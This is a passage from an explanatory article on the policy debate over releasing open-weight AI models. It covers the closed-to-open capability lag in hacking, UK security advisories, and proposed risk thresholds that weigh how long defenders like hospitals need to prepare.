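These proposals would also help Anthropic commercially, since the first two would slow its Chinese competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that closer scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Even identical tests would be harder on open developers, because they have to change the model itself if it fails, while a closed developer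 can add a filter and try again. But this extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, so it is a reason to design the tests carefully rather than drop them.

OpenAI's position has been less settled. Axios described the company as Anthropic's ally on 22 July, days before OpenAI signed the open letter against restrictions.

### How long defenders have

Even Lambert, who thinks the dangers of today's models have been exaggerated, does not want the world's most capable model to be open. He calls the lag between closed and open models a "natural buffer". For a few months, only a company that can monitor its customers offers the new capability, and everyone else can prepare for its wider release.

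The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their risks because two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. If open models remain four to seven months behind, one will be able to solve the test between April and July 2027.

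Whether that is enough time depends on who has to prepare. A software company can repair its product in days, but a hospital with equipment that runs on outdated software may need a year or more to replace it, and would still be exposed when the open model was released.

Tse and colleagues build this into their proposed risk thresholds. They would judge a model by its abilities, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. A release that would be reckless one year could therefore be acceptable the next, once hospitals had replaced their old systems. For a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, a delay of seven months would make little difference, because vaccines and other defences take years to prepare. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower warning level for dangerous abilities in open models than in closed ones, because an open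 developer can't add protections after release.
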